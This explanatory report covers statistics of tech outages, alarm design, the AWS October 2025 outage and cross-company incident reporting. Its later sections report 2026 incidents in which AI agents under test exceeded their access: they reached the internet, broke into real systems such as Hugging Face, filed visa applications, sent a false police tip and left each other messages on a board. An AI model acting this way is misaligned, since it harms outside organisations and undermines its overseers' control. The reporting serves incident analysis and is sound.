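Kerravala says that, as far as anyone can tell, the six outages were unrelated. The US government and most of the companies said the same, according to WFTV's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*. Many people found this hard to believe, but the Poisson formula, applied earlier to Downdetector's counts for the same week, shows how surprising six independent outages would be.

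Suppose major outages happen independently at an average rate of *λ* a week. The chance of six or more in a given week is

P(*N* ≥ 6) = 1 − Σ e^(−*λ*) *λ*ᵏ/*k*!, summing over *k* from 0 to 5

If outages follow a Poisson distribution with a mean (*λ*) of 1.5 per week, the chance of six or more in a given week is about 0.45%. This is weaker evidence of a connection than it seems, because nobody chose this particular week in advance, and six outages in a week in March would have been just as striking. The chance that at least one of 52 separate weeks has six or more is 1 − 0.9955⁵², or about 21%.

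The rate of 1.5 is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it.

| Assumed outages a week | Six or more in a given week | In at least one of 52 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06% | 3% |
| 1.5 | 0.45% | 21% |
| 2 | 1.7% | 58% |
| 3 | 8.4% | 99% |

Published counts don't establish the rate, because they define an outage differently. *Why it feels like your favorite websites keep going down* (Eadicicco, 2025) reports that ThousandEyes had logged 12 major outages in 2025 by 18 November, or about 0.26 a week. At that rate, the chance of six in a given week would be roughly one in three million. *2020-2022 global network outage report and internet health check* (Bednarz, 2024) reports that the same firm counted 347 network outages of all sizes in one week of December 2022. Neither count matches the scope of Kerravala's list, which includes a payroll company and an air traffic network. A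 valid test needs the same definition of an outage for the week in question and for the weeks used to calculate the rate.

Adding more outages to the list doesn't strengthen the case for a connection either. The Free Press Journal also names Claude, Amazon's cloud, Marriott and the National Security Agency (NSA), which brings the total to ten. An analyst who counts problems with a hotel chain's website should count them in ordinary weeks too, which would make the normal rate much higher than 1.5 a week. Ten outages would be almost impossible at 1.5 a week, but less surprising at the higher rate. The longer list may also count one failure twice. Microsoft's outage caused errors in Anthropic's connector to Microsoft 365, so an analyst would have to check that the Claude entry refers to a different failure. Kerravala mentions that customers of other banks had trouble paying people at Chase,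 which should be counted as part of the Chase outage.

Even 21% is too low, because it counts outages in fixed weeks, whereas people notice six outages in any seven days. With *λ* again at 1.5, a standard approximation for moving windows gives a chance of a little over half that such a run will occur within a year.

How unusual the week was also depends on what one counts. TechRadar's *'Plan for more disruption, not less'* (2026) cites an analysis by Rohit Krishnan, who found it was probably the worst run of outages since August 2013. It also quotes Ookla's Luke Kehoe, who said Americans had filed more complaints than in any other week of the past year, while the number of services with problems was higher than in "all but a few weeks". The size of the Microsoft outage explains much of the record number of complaints. The number of services is closer to the count required for the Poisson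 test, and by that measure a few other weeks in the year were as bad or worse.

### Independent outages under shared pressure

The Poisson calculation also assumes a constant rate. Suppose the average is still 1.5 outages a week, but half the weeks average one and the other half average two. The chance of six or more in a random week nearly doubles, to 0.86%, and the chance of at least one such week in a year rises from 21% to 36%. This increase occurs because some weeks are riskier than others, even though no outage causes another and no two share a defect.

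econjared, in *All Those Glitches and the Law of Truly Large Numbers*, makes both points. With enough companies and enough days, strange coincidences are bound to happen, just as a roulette wheel in Monte Carlo once landed on black 26 times in a row. But roulette spins don't affect one another and the odds never change, whereas companies may all be under the same pressure. CBS News' *Epic tech fails now do more economic harm than many natural disasters* (2026) reports that Anderson Economic Group saw more disruptions in 2026 than in any year since 2003, though its count includes cyberattacks. A year earlier, ThousandEyes had told Eadicicco that the number of outages was steady and that each one simply affected more people.

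In WGCU's *What's going on with all the tech outages?* (2026), Chris Krebs, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency, says there is no evidence of a cyberattack or a common patch behind the outages. Like Senator Warner, he still suspects that the rush to patch flaws found by AI was a common factor. A Hebrew opinion column, ynet's *איך קונספירציה נולדת*, repeats a claim that bank and agency officials told members of Congress much the same, but the columnist doesn't know who they were.

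The stated causes give this theory little support so far, since none of the six organisations blamed a security patch. TechRadar does mention security patches in connection with the NSA's outage, but that outage isn't on Kerravala's list. A proper test would use the trigger field of each organisation's incident records. For every outage, an investigator would check whether the organisation had installed a security patch in the previous week, then do the same for ordinary weeks. If patches came before most of the outages but were rare otherwise, Krebs would probably be right. If these organisations install patches every week, finding one before each outage wouldn't support the theory.

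A more obvious pattern in the table of stated causes is that at least four of the six outages involved deliberate work on the system: Microsoft's fix, Workday's test, the new router and Apple's update. Whether that is surprising depends on how often such work contributes to outages in general. If it contributes to 60% of them, the probability of seeing it in four or more out of six by chance is 54%. If it contributes to only 30%, the probability is 7%. The 60% and 30% are assumptions, but an operator with well-coded incident records could replace them with a measured rate.

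An operator can also run these tests on its own incidents, where the count and the normal rate come from the same rulebook. It should expect some false clusters. If it ran a weekly test on each of TSGuard's 97 detailed causes, and each test had a 0.45% chance of flagging a coincidence, it would see a false cluster about every two weeks.

Predicting the next case is the best protection against seeing patterns in hindsight. On 14 January 2026, while a Verizon outage was still in the news, Hochstein publicly predicted that the investigation would find planned maintenance among the contributing factors (*Verizon outage report predictions*, 2026). He knew nothing about the cause, but the last four major telecom outages he had read about had all involved planned maintenance. A single correct prediction would prove little, particularly if maintenance contributes to most telecom outages. But an engineering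 team that writes down its guess at the start of every incident and compares it with the final report will learn within a year how far to trust its sense that it has seen a failure before.

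## Setting alarms and acting on them

A warning helps only if a person or a program acts on it in time. A very sensitive alarm catches more failures but also interrupts engineers with false warnings, until they stop paying attention. The right response depends on the warning, and the wrong response can make an outage worse.

### How well current alarms work

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Yan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares hundreds of thousands of incidents at Microsoft's generative AI services with the same number at its other cloud services, all from June 2020 to February 2024.

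| | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people reported, not monitors | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among monitors' reports | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| False alarms among people's reports | 6.6% | 4.8% |
| Average time to resolve an incident (the company hides the unit) | 1.12 | 0.65 |

Excluding false alarms, monitors were the first to report about 60% of incidents at AI services and 86% at other services. These figures are rough estimates of recall, the share of real failures that an alarm catches. They are probably too high, because failures that nobody noticed aren't counted.

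Yan and colleagues give several reasons for the gap. Almost half of the AI services (45.9%) were still in development or preview. Many of their monitors were adapted from ones built for other kinds of service and don't detect bad answers. Invalid outputs made up 14.5% of the severe incidents, and users were often the ones who noticed them. The AI services also had only 25.9 distinct monitors for every 100 monitor-reported incidents, compared with 74.4 elsewhere. This ratio is ambiguous, because a few oversensitive monitors that open hundreds of tickets would lower it even at a well-monitored service.

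Ranganathan and colleagues blame the false alarms mainly on sensitive thresholds. One monitor in their study opens a severe incident when more than 4% of requests fail within an hour. If 1% of requests normally fail, a service that receives 50 requests an hour will set off this alarm by chance about once every three days, because three failures are enough. A service that receives 5,000 an hour will practically never set it off by chance. The researchers recommend thresholds that adapt to each service, particularly where traffic is low.

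In their study of Microsoft's inference platform, automatic alarms came before any customer's report in 115 of the 156 severe incidents (74%) from April to June 2025. This figure isn't comparable with the earlier one because the study covers only severe incidents on one platform, though it may reflect better monitoring. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) still cites the 38.3% as its evidence of gaps in automatic detection, although the newest incidents it counted were over two years old by then.

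Automatic detection also seems to speed up repairs. Yan and colleagues found that 90.7% of the AI incidents reported by monitors went to the right team on the first attempt, and that engineers resolved these incidents faster than ones reported by people. The monitor's ticket names the failing service and often links to a troubleshooting guide. Some of the difference may be because monitors catch the easier failures.

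### Why most warnings of rare failures are false

The 11% false-alarm rate comes from monitors that mostly detect failures already under way. Predicting a failure is much harder, because the warning signs are rare and there are many chances to be wrong.

Suppose a program checks a service every five minutes, or 105,120 times a year, and four of those checks fall just before a serious failure. The program raises an alarm on 99% of the checks that precede a serious failure and on 0.1% of the others. In a year it will raise about 4 true alarms and 105 false ones. Its precision, the share of alarms followed by a real failure, is therefore under 4%.

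More generally, let *s* be the share of checks that come just before a failure (the base rate), *H* the recall and *F* the share of ordinary checks that set off an alarm. Then

precision = *sH*/(*sH* + (1 − *s*)*F*)

Perfect recall would barely improve precision. To reach 50% precision, the program would have to raise a false alarm on fewer than 0.004% of ordinary checks, about 25 times less often than it does now.

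One way to reduce false alarms is to wait for two alarms in a row before acting. If false alarms were independent, two in a row would occur only about once in ten years. But whatever caused the first one, such as an unusual batch job, is often still present five minutes later, so the real improvement would be smaller. Waiting also uses up five minutes of lead time.

Writers use "false-alarm rate" to mean either the share of ordinary checks that produce an alarm, which is 0.1% in this example, or the share of alarms that are false, which is 96%. Yan and colleagues report the second, but a vendor that advertises a false-alarm rate of 0.1% may well mean the first.

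### When a doubtful alarm is worth acting on

An alarm that is wrong 96% of the time can still be useful if acting on it is cheap. Weather forecasters have a standard rule for this. If protection costs *C* and prevents a loss of *L*, it pays on average to act when the probability of the event, *p*, satisfies

*p* > *C*/*L*

If moving traffic to a reserve site costs $20,000 and prevents a $1 million outage, the threshold for acting is a 2% chance of an outage. The alarm in the example indicates a higher chance than that. Responding to all 109 alarms would cost $2.18 million a year, whereas doing nothing would cost $4 million in outages.

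*The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) derives the conditions under which a warning system does better than never acting. One condition is that the system raises fewer than *H* × *L*/*C* alarms for each real failure. Here the limit is 0.99 × 50, or about 50, and the program raises about 27.

The result depends on how well the action works. If moving the traffic prevents only half of the damage, the loss avoided is $500,000 and the threshold doubles to 4%. The total cost would then be $4.18 million, slightly more than the cost of doing nothing. An operator who has never tested the reserve site doesn't know how much of the damage the move would prevent.

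Operators should also apply the rule to the weakest alarms separately, not just to the average. For example, if the program scores each alarm, the 22 high-scoring alarms might include two real failures and the 87 low-scoring alarms the other two. The low-scoring alarms would then be right 2.3% of the time, which makes them just worth acting on. If they included only one real failure, they would be right 1.1% of the time, and the operator should raise the threshold to exclude them, even though overall precision would still be above 2%. An operator would set the threshold for a detector such as Minder, which compares machines in a training job, by lowering it until the weakest alarms are only just worth acting on.

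Engineers can often take a cheaper step before the move by investigating the alarm. If an investigation costs $200 and rules out nine in ten false alarms without dismissing a real one, the yearly cost falls from $2.18 million to about $310,000. This works only if the lead time is long enough for both the investigation and the move.

A company might reasonably accept more false alarms than the rule suggests. The rule minimises the average loss, but a company that could survive one outage in a year but not three will care more about avoiding a very bad year. In Stephenson's example, forecasts are made daily for a month, the hazard occurs about once in 30 days, and protection costs a tenth of the loss. A false alarm rate of 8% of uneventful days gives the lowest average loss, while a rate of 23% is best for limiting very large total losses.

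He also cautions that forecasts usually catch a smaller share of extreme events as those events become rarer. The limit on alarms per failure falls as recall falls, so a system for the rarest events may be worth running only if it issues warnings less often than the events occur. The 99% recall in the example is therefore a generous assumption for a type of failure that happens four times a year.

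### Engineers who stop responding

The calculations so far assume that somebody acts on every alarm. After dozens of false ones, engineers may start to ignore them, which is called alarm fatigue.

Suppose engineers who receive all 109 alarms respond to only 20% of them and can't tell which are real. The yearly cost, including the outages they fail to prevent, rises from $2.18 million to $3.64 million. If they receive only the 22 high-scoring alarms, they might respond to 90%, and the cost would be $2.60 million. Sending every alarm is better if engineers respond to all of them, but if the volume makes them ignore most, it may be better to send only the high-scoring ones and accept that two failures will come without warning.

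Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, add this effect to the forecasters' rule. They estimate that a false alarm costs the villagers in the fable $60 in lost work and that a wolf would cost them $600 in sheep, so under that rule the boy should raise the alarm even when he thinks a wolf is only 10% likely. Up to nine in ten of his warnings could then be false, but the villagers would lose patience at a much lower rate of false alarms.

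In their model, the share of people who respond is *q* = *w*^*λ*, where *w* is the lowest probability at which the forecaster issues a warning and *λ* measures how intolerant people are of false alarms. If protection costs 1% of the loss and everyone always responds, the best value of *w* is 0.01. With mild intolerance (*λ* of about 0.2), the best value can rise to about 0.30, and using it can cut average costs by more than half.

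That improvement requires high-probability forecasts to be fairly common. When they are rare and people are very intolerant of false alarms, adjusting the threshold saves less than 5%, because people respond almost only to near-certain warnings, which are very rare. The formula for *q* is also an assumption, and Roulston and Smith say that the real relationship is poorly understood. An operator could measure it by recording how often and how quickly engineers respond to each type of alarm.

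Systems can produce far more alarms than anyone could read. For *AlertGuardian*, Yu, Mai and colleagues (2026) collected nine days of alerts from more than 200 systems at a large internet company. Over 70% of the systems produced at least 200 alerts a minute on average, or 288,000 a day. Some produced tens of thousands a day without failing. One system had 59,607 alert rules, many of which duplicated each other because different engineers had written them. Other rules used fixed limits that normal fluctuations kept crossing, or went off every night when a machine restarted on schedule.

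One alert filter adds an artificial alert that goes off every minute and learns which real alerts tend to occur alongside it. Because the artificial alert is always on, the real alerts that accompany it are the ones that sound whether or not anything is wrong. Removing them cut the number of alerts from 288,000 a day by 94.8%. That still leaves one about every six seconds, so the system also groups and summarises the remaining alerts. Treating constant alerts as noise is risky because some dangerous conditions are constant too. For example, a service that has run without enough spare capacity for a month might produce this kind of alert.

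The filter doesn't remove the bad rules that cause the noise, so Yu and colleagues also used language models to propose changes to 1,174 of them. Engineers accepted 375, or 32%. That is a useful number of improvements, but the acceptance rate suggests that such a system shouldn't rewrite alert rules without review.

Engineers can also misjudge an alarm because they acted on it. If an engineer moves traffic in response to a warning and no outage follows, the alarm will look false, even if the move prevented one. It helps to record both whether an outage followed and whether the condition was real, for instance whether the queue had grown to five seconds.

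An alarm is also easier to trust if it makes clear who should act. *A Feature Engineering Approach for Business Impact-Oriented Failure Detection* (Porcelli, 2025) describes one for TIPS, a European system that settles instant payments between banks. It divides the time each payment takes into two phases inside TIPS and one spent waiting for the receiving bank. If only the phases inside TIPS slow down, the fault is probably in TIPS, and if only the waiting time grows, the fault is probably outside it. The fall in completed payments determines the severity.

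During a real incident in August 2023, waiting times rose from under a second to over ten seconds and the number of completed payments fell by 79%, while the inside phases stayed normal. The rules classified this as a critical outside failure, and investigators later confirmed a problem at a network provider, so restarting TIPS's own servers would not have helped. The method also gave sensible answers in simulated incidents, but the evaluation tested whether known disturbances showed up, not how often the method would raise false alarms. The two rules also cannot locate the failure when both the inside phases and the waiting time are abnormal, which is likely in a cascade.

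### Detecting a small drop that lasts

Fixed thresholds are poor at detecting silent degradation, because a small fall in quality looks like an ordinary bad day. The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, adds up small daily shortfalls until the total is too large to be plausibly due to chance.

In the earlier example, the model normally gets 800 of 1,000 daily test prompts right. Suppose this number has a day-to-day standard deviation of 12, and the operator wants to detect a lasting drop of 12 right answers.

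1. Choose an allowance, *k*, usually half of the drop to be detected. Here it is 6, so only scores below 794 count as shortfalls.
2. Each day, add 794 minus the score to a running sum. A good day makes the sum smaller.
3. If the sum falls below zero, reset it to zero, so that a run of good days can't hide a later decline.
4. Raise an alarm when the sum exceeds a limit, *h*, often four or five standard deviations. Here four would be 48.

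If *x*ₜ is the score on day *t*, the running sum is

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + 794 − *x*ₜ)

In the following example, a bug lowers the quality of answers from day 4.

| Day | Right answers | 794 minus the score | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 806 | −12 | 0 |
| 2 | 789 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 803 | −9 | 0 |
| 4 | 785 | 9 | 9 |
| 5 | 791 | 3 | 12 |
| 6 | 779 | 15 | 27 |
| 7 | 796 | −2 | 25 |
| 8 | 783 | 11 | 36 |
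| 9 | 787 | 7 | 43 |
| 10 | 790 | 4 | 47 |
| 11 | 783 | 11 | 58 |

The alarm sounds on day 11, the eighth day of the bug, although no single score would have looked alarming. The sum was last at zero on day 3, which suggests that the trouble began on day 4, so an engineer knows where to look in the log of recent changes.

Engineers choose *k* and *h* using the average run length, the average number of readings before an alarm. The statistical software company SAS recommends that it be long when the process is on target and short after a shift. The table gives approximate values for three rules, assuming that daily scores are independent and normally distributed.

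| Rule | Average days between false alarms | Average days to detect a drop of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Running sum above 48 | 340 | 8 |
| Running sum above 60 | 940 | 10 |
| One day's score below 764 (three standard deviations) | 740 | 44 |

Raising the limit from 48 to 60 cuts false alarms by almost two-thirds but delays detection by about two days. Either limit detects the drop much sooner than a limit on single scores. SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)* gives an average of 370 readings between false alarms for the ordinary three-standard-deviation rule. That is half the figure in the table because the ordinary rule also raises an alarm for unusually high scores.

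If false alarms are too frequent, the operator can also raise the allowance. SigmaXL cites a recommendation to use 0.9 standard deviations instead of the usual 0.5, although this makes the test slower to detect small drops. After a new release, the operator can start the sum partway to its limit, so that an immediate problem sets off the alarm sooner. According to JMP, another maker of statistical software, this head start has little effect when the process is in control.

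The test is slow to detect small drops. On the assumptions used earlier, Anthropic's routing error would at first have lowered this score by only 1.6, which a test with a limit of 60 would take about 320 days on average to detect. It would detect a drop of 32 in about three days, no better than a limit on single scores. If bad days tend to follow each other for harmless reasons, false alarms will be more frequent than in the table. They also become more frequent as the number of tests grows, and an operator who runs 100 tests with a limit of 60 should expect one about every nine days.

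### Choosing a response

The table matches six common responses to the warnings they suit.

| Response | Suitable warning | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Load shedding: rejecting some requests so that the rest succeed | The queue is getting older, or the margin is negative | Some customers get no service |
| Retry limits | Repeated requests are a growing share of traffic | They have to be in customers' software beforehand |
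| Circuit breaker: cutting off a failing component for a while | One component returns many errors or timeouts | It doesn't react to a wrong answer that arrives on time |
| Isolation: separating customers, servers or regions | Trouble in one part is starting to affect others | Separate parts can't share spare capacity |
| Rollback: returning to an earlier version | Errors rise or quality falls soon after a change | It is slow or impossible if the change is old |
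| Pausing changes | The margin is shrinking, or something is abnormal for unknown reasons | It also delays repairs and security patches |

Load shedding works best when the operator decides in advance which requests matter least. The Microsoft inference platform capped the number of requests and tokens waiting at the load balancer and set limits on individual customers after bursts of work overwhelmed its image and reasoning models. Load shedding doesn't fix silent degradation, because the remaining customers still get the same poor answers.

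A simple retry limit can greatly raise the load at which an overloaded server recovers. With three retries for each request, the earlier server with a capacity of 1,000 requests a second could recover only when new requests fell below 250 a second. If the software limits retries to 10% of new requests, the server receives at most 1.1 attempts for each new request and can recover at up to about 909 new requests a second.

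In Paul and Nandy's fault-injection tests, circuit breakers kept most failures from spreading, but those failures produced errors. To cut off a component that gives wrong answers that look normal, an operator would first need a way to check the content of those answers.

Isolation has to be in place before a failure occurs. Ranganathan and colleagues report that 96% of the severe incidents affected only one endpoint (the address through which customers reach a particular model), which they take as a sign of effective containment. They also gave important customers separate endpoints so that a surge from other customers would not affect them.

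In the study by Yan and colleagues, rollback was the most common planned repair, used in 15.2% of severe AI incidents. Bugs in code caused 21.5% of the incidents, but engineers resolved only 7.6% by changing code, because writing and testing a fix takes too long. They resolved another 22.4% with improvised measures, such as blocking one abusive user. In 19.7% of cases the service recovered by itself.

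Since so many incidents resolve themselves, a weak warning may call only for a pause in changes and closer attention. Pausing changes for a few hours does little harm and is easy to reverse. In the Microsoft 365 outage, postponing the maintenance that took 14% of capacity offline might have left enough servers to get through the afternoon, though it would not have removed the defect behind the outage.

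### The AWS outage of October 2025

On 19 and 20 October 2025 (Pacific time), Amazon Web Services (AWS) had an outage of more than 14 hours in its Northern Virginia region. heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025) reports that it disabled the messaging app Signal for hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) shows how automation started the failure and then repeatedly prolonged it.

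Many AWS services store data in a database called DynamoDB and look up its network addresses through DNS. One program, the Planner, regularly writes a new plan listing the addresses to use. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, run independently in separate locations and apply the plans.

Just before midnight, one Enactor became unusually slow. It had checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, but before it applied that plan, a second Enactor installed a much newer one and began deleting old plans. The slow Enactor then overwrote the newer plan with its own, which the second Enactor deleted because it was out of date. This removed every address for DynamoDB in the region and left the system in a state that no Enactor could repair. Running three Enactors protected the system against the loss of a machine, but not against a flaw that all three shared.

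The failure began at 11:48 p.m. Engineers identified the DNS problem at 12:38 a.m. and had restored all the addresses by 2:25. They also had to repair some of their own tools, because those depended on DynamoDB.

A second failure followed in EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers. EC2's management software has to renew a lease on each physical machine every few minutes. Without DynamoDB, the leases had been expiring. When the database came back, the software tried to renew them all at once, but there were so many that attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this metastable failure. At 4:14 a.m., after trying several other measures, engineers limited the incoming work and restarted some of the management servers, which cleared the queues. All the leases were back by 5:28.

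New virtual servers could now start, but the software that connects them to the network had a backlog of its own. Load balancers began sending health checks to servers that had no network connection yet. The checks failed, so the automation removed working capacity, then put it back when the next check succeeded. This constant switching overloaded the health-check system, and the resulting delays triggered an automatic failover that took still more capacity out of service.

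Customers were having connection errors from 5:30 a.m., and monitoring detected the problem at 6:52. The automatic failover, a safety mechanism, was removing equipment that worked. Engineers switched it off at 9:36, 2 hours and 44 minutes after the alarm, which let the healthy capacity return and resolved the errors.

The customer-support site failed in a different way. It switched to another region as planned, but it locked out legitimate users because the system that supplies account data returned wrong answers. The site's designers had prepared only for that system to fail. A circuit breaker that reacts only to errors would have had the same weakness.

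AWS turned off the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could correct them and add protection against bad plans. It also said it would limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove during a failover, test the lease-recovery process at scale, and limit incoming work based on queue length.

### Automatic or human response

The AWS outage also supports automating some of these decisions. No engineer could have intervened in the moment between the old plan's installation and its deletion, but a simple automatic rule against deleting the plan in use would have prevented the failure. Automation is generally more useful when a failure spreads quickly.

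The cost-loss rule extends to this choice. Suppose a real failure costs $5,000 a minute, and a person needs 20 minutes to confirm an alarm and respond. The delay costs $100,000 if the alarm is real. A program responds at once, but does $20,000 of damage if the alarm is false. If *p* is the chance that the alarm is real, the automatic response is cheaper when

*p* × 100,000 > (1 − *p*) × 20,000

which means when *p* is above about 17%. The program with a precision of under 4% should therefore alert a person, while an alarm that is right half the time should trigger the response directly. This assumes that the person always decides correctly, which favours the human side.

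It also assumes that a wrong automatic action does limited damage, which wasn't true at AWS or at Microsoft, where automatic redirection of traffic overloaded one gateway server after another. Operators can limit the damage by capping what automation may do. Suppose 100 servers carry the work of 70 fully loaded ones, and health checks report that 40 have failed. If the automation removes all 40, the other 60 would have to run at 117% of capacity. If it may remove at most 20, the remaining 80 run at 88%, and an engineer can find out whether the checks are wrong. If the checks were right, some requests will fail, but removing all 40 would also have overloaded the service. With *N* servers and enough work to fully load *D* of them, automation should never remove more than *N* − *D* without also reducing the load.

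A person is more useful when the situation is unfamiliar. The engineers at AWS had to work out that healthy machines were failing their checks, which no rule in the system allowed for. But people are slow. Ranganathan and colleagues recorded no fully automatic responses, and a quarter of the incidents took longer than about 32 hours to resolve in April 2025 and longer than 49 hours in May. They recommend automating restarts, traffic routing and capacity increases. They report that restarts and rerouting restored service faster than code changes, though engineers probably used code changes on the harder problems.

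Operators can sensibly automate small, reversible actions, such as limiting retries or removing one server, and require a person's approval before moving a region's traffic or shutting off a large share of capacity. Approval would come too late for failures that spread in seconds, so operators have to set the limits in advance and test them. Engineers also need a quick way to switch off the automation without relying on the systems it controls, and practice in recognising when to do so.

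## Reporting incidents and near misses across organisations

Operators learn mainly from their own incidents, and each has few serious ones. If several operators pool their reports, they may find a pattern that each has seen only once or not at all. In 2026, AI agents at several companies took unauthorised actions on outside computer systems during training or tests. Some went unnoticed for months, until another company's report prompted a search.

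### Unauthorised actions by AI agents in 2026

AI companies test how well their models can attack computers, usually by having an agent break into a simulated network. In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's tests reached the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July, and Anthropic responded by searching its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The six runs used test environments from an outside firm called Irregular, and an error had left those environments connected to the internet. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet connection, so the models mostly treated the real systems as part of the exercise.

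Irregular then told OpenAI about a similar incident. OpenAI (2026) disclosed it together with a case at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests models. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that Meta confirmed an incident at Irregular in August, and that Google has acknowledged one in a misconfigured test environment. Most of the dates for Anthropic and OpenAI come from the companies' own reports, including OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The date of Anthropic's fourth incident comes from Mint's *From OpenAI to Meta Muse, AI agents are making decisions without humans*, and the Meta and Google rows also rely on press reports.

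| Company | Event | When it happened | When the company knew | When the company's role became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Three breaches in Irregular's tests | From April | 24 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic | A fourth incident | January | September | September |
| OpenAI | Breach of Hugging Face | 11–13 July, with signs from May | 20 July | 21 July |
| OpenAI | Breach of a website in Irregular's tests | Not stated | 29 July | 4 August |
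| OpenAI | Unauthorised actions in UK AISI's tests | Between 25 and 28 July | 3 August | 4 August |
| Meta | Breach in Irregular's tests | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | By 7 August |
| Google | Access to outside systems in tests | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | By late 2026 |

By 26 September, OpenAI had notified over 100 organisations its models might have affected. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live US State Department website in May and August. *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that another Anthropic model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website in July.

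### Patterns in the pooled reports

Pooling incident reports can make repeated failures much easier to notice. Anthropic reported three incidents in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000. If every run carried the same independent risk, a small testing firm with 5,000 runs would have about a 0.5% chance of seeing the two or more incidents it would need to notice a repeat. Twenty such firms that pooled their reports would have about a 63% chance.

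Pooling reports also helped to locate the fault. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that one partner, Irregular, had built the tests in all four of Anthropic's incidents. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular, and judging from Anthropic's records alone, the mistake could have been specific to how the two companies worked together. Soon after Anthropic's announcement, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern, which was reasonable at the time. By 7 August, Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) had linked incidents at three companies to Irregular. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* confirms that some of its environments had internet access by mistake. OpenAI and Anthropic each describe a test whose fictional target had the same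 name as a real website, but neither says whether it was the same test.

Many of the incidents also began when an agent couldn't finish its task. In two of Anthropic's three July cases, the agent failed to reach its simulated target and found a real one instead. The visa applications started when a practice copy of the form did not load. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes an October incident in which a firm called Trajectory Labs gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up, and the agents tried to break into the live website of the research group Epoch AI. In the test that led to the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

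Grouping these events by how they developed, as described earlier, would put the visa forms and the break-ins together, whereas sorting by harm would separate them. Seen together, they suggest that an agent being stuck for a long time, or losing contact with its practice target, is a warning sign. The known cases all went wrong, and most stuck agents probably just fail at their task. But little is lost by stopping a stalled test, so even an alarm that is often false would be worth having.

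### Would an earlier warning have helped?

OpenAI could have warned other organisations almost two months before its announcement. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving each other messages on a message board and reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded an internal server and caused an outage. The leaders who handled the resulting security incident did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Engineers repaired the server, the tests resumed, and the agents broke into Hugging Face within days. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) describes several missed signals. To warn other organisations, OpenAI first needed to get the information to the right people internally.

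Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI's announcement and found three incidents by the next day. If a warning had reached Anthropic in early June, the same search seven weeks earlier could have uncovered the April incidents, and Irregular could have disconnected its environments before the later tests. A warning without technical detail, such as "our test agents reached the internet, so check yours", would have been enough. However, Anthropic might have reacted more slowly to a private note about an apparently minor problem. Its July search also missed the January incident.

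The companies already had a way to send such a note. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The agreement covers vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, but it is unclear how much the members use it. Anthropic says OpenAI's public announcement prompted its search.

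Anthropic and Irregular could not have warned anyone in the spring, because neither knew that the tests were connected to the internet. Once Anthropic found out, it quickly told Irregular, on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI two days later. A supplier that serves several competitors can pass on warnings that those competitors might not give each other. Contracts can require such warnings, and participants at a May NIST workshop called for stronger terms on incident notification, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

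UK AISI's case shows the limits of such a warning. It started its tests four days after OpenAI's announcement. It deliberately gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, but did not tell them what they were allowed to use it for. It later identified 19 unauthorised events, two of which involved an OpenAI model. In one of those two, the OpenAI agent used an access key that another company's agent had left publicly accessible. Neither company could have reconstructed that sequence from its own records.

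### What developers must report

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, by Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, compares the definitions in three reporting laws. The EU start dates in the table come from The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The New York deadline is the one Governor Kathy Hochul announced when she signed the act.

| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
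|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Developers of frontier models (the most capable ones) | Developers of frontier models |
| What counts | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | Death or injury from theft of, or tampering with, a model or from loss of control of it; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer to escape control and so materially raises catastrophic risk | Same as California |
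| Deadline | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
| Near misses | No | Only the deception case, and not in a test designed to provoke deception | Same as California |
| Start | In practice 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

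The EU dates are when Article 73 starts to apply in practice, because it covers only high-risk systems and the 2026 changes postponed the rules for those systems. An earlier version of New York's act used a much higher threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

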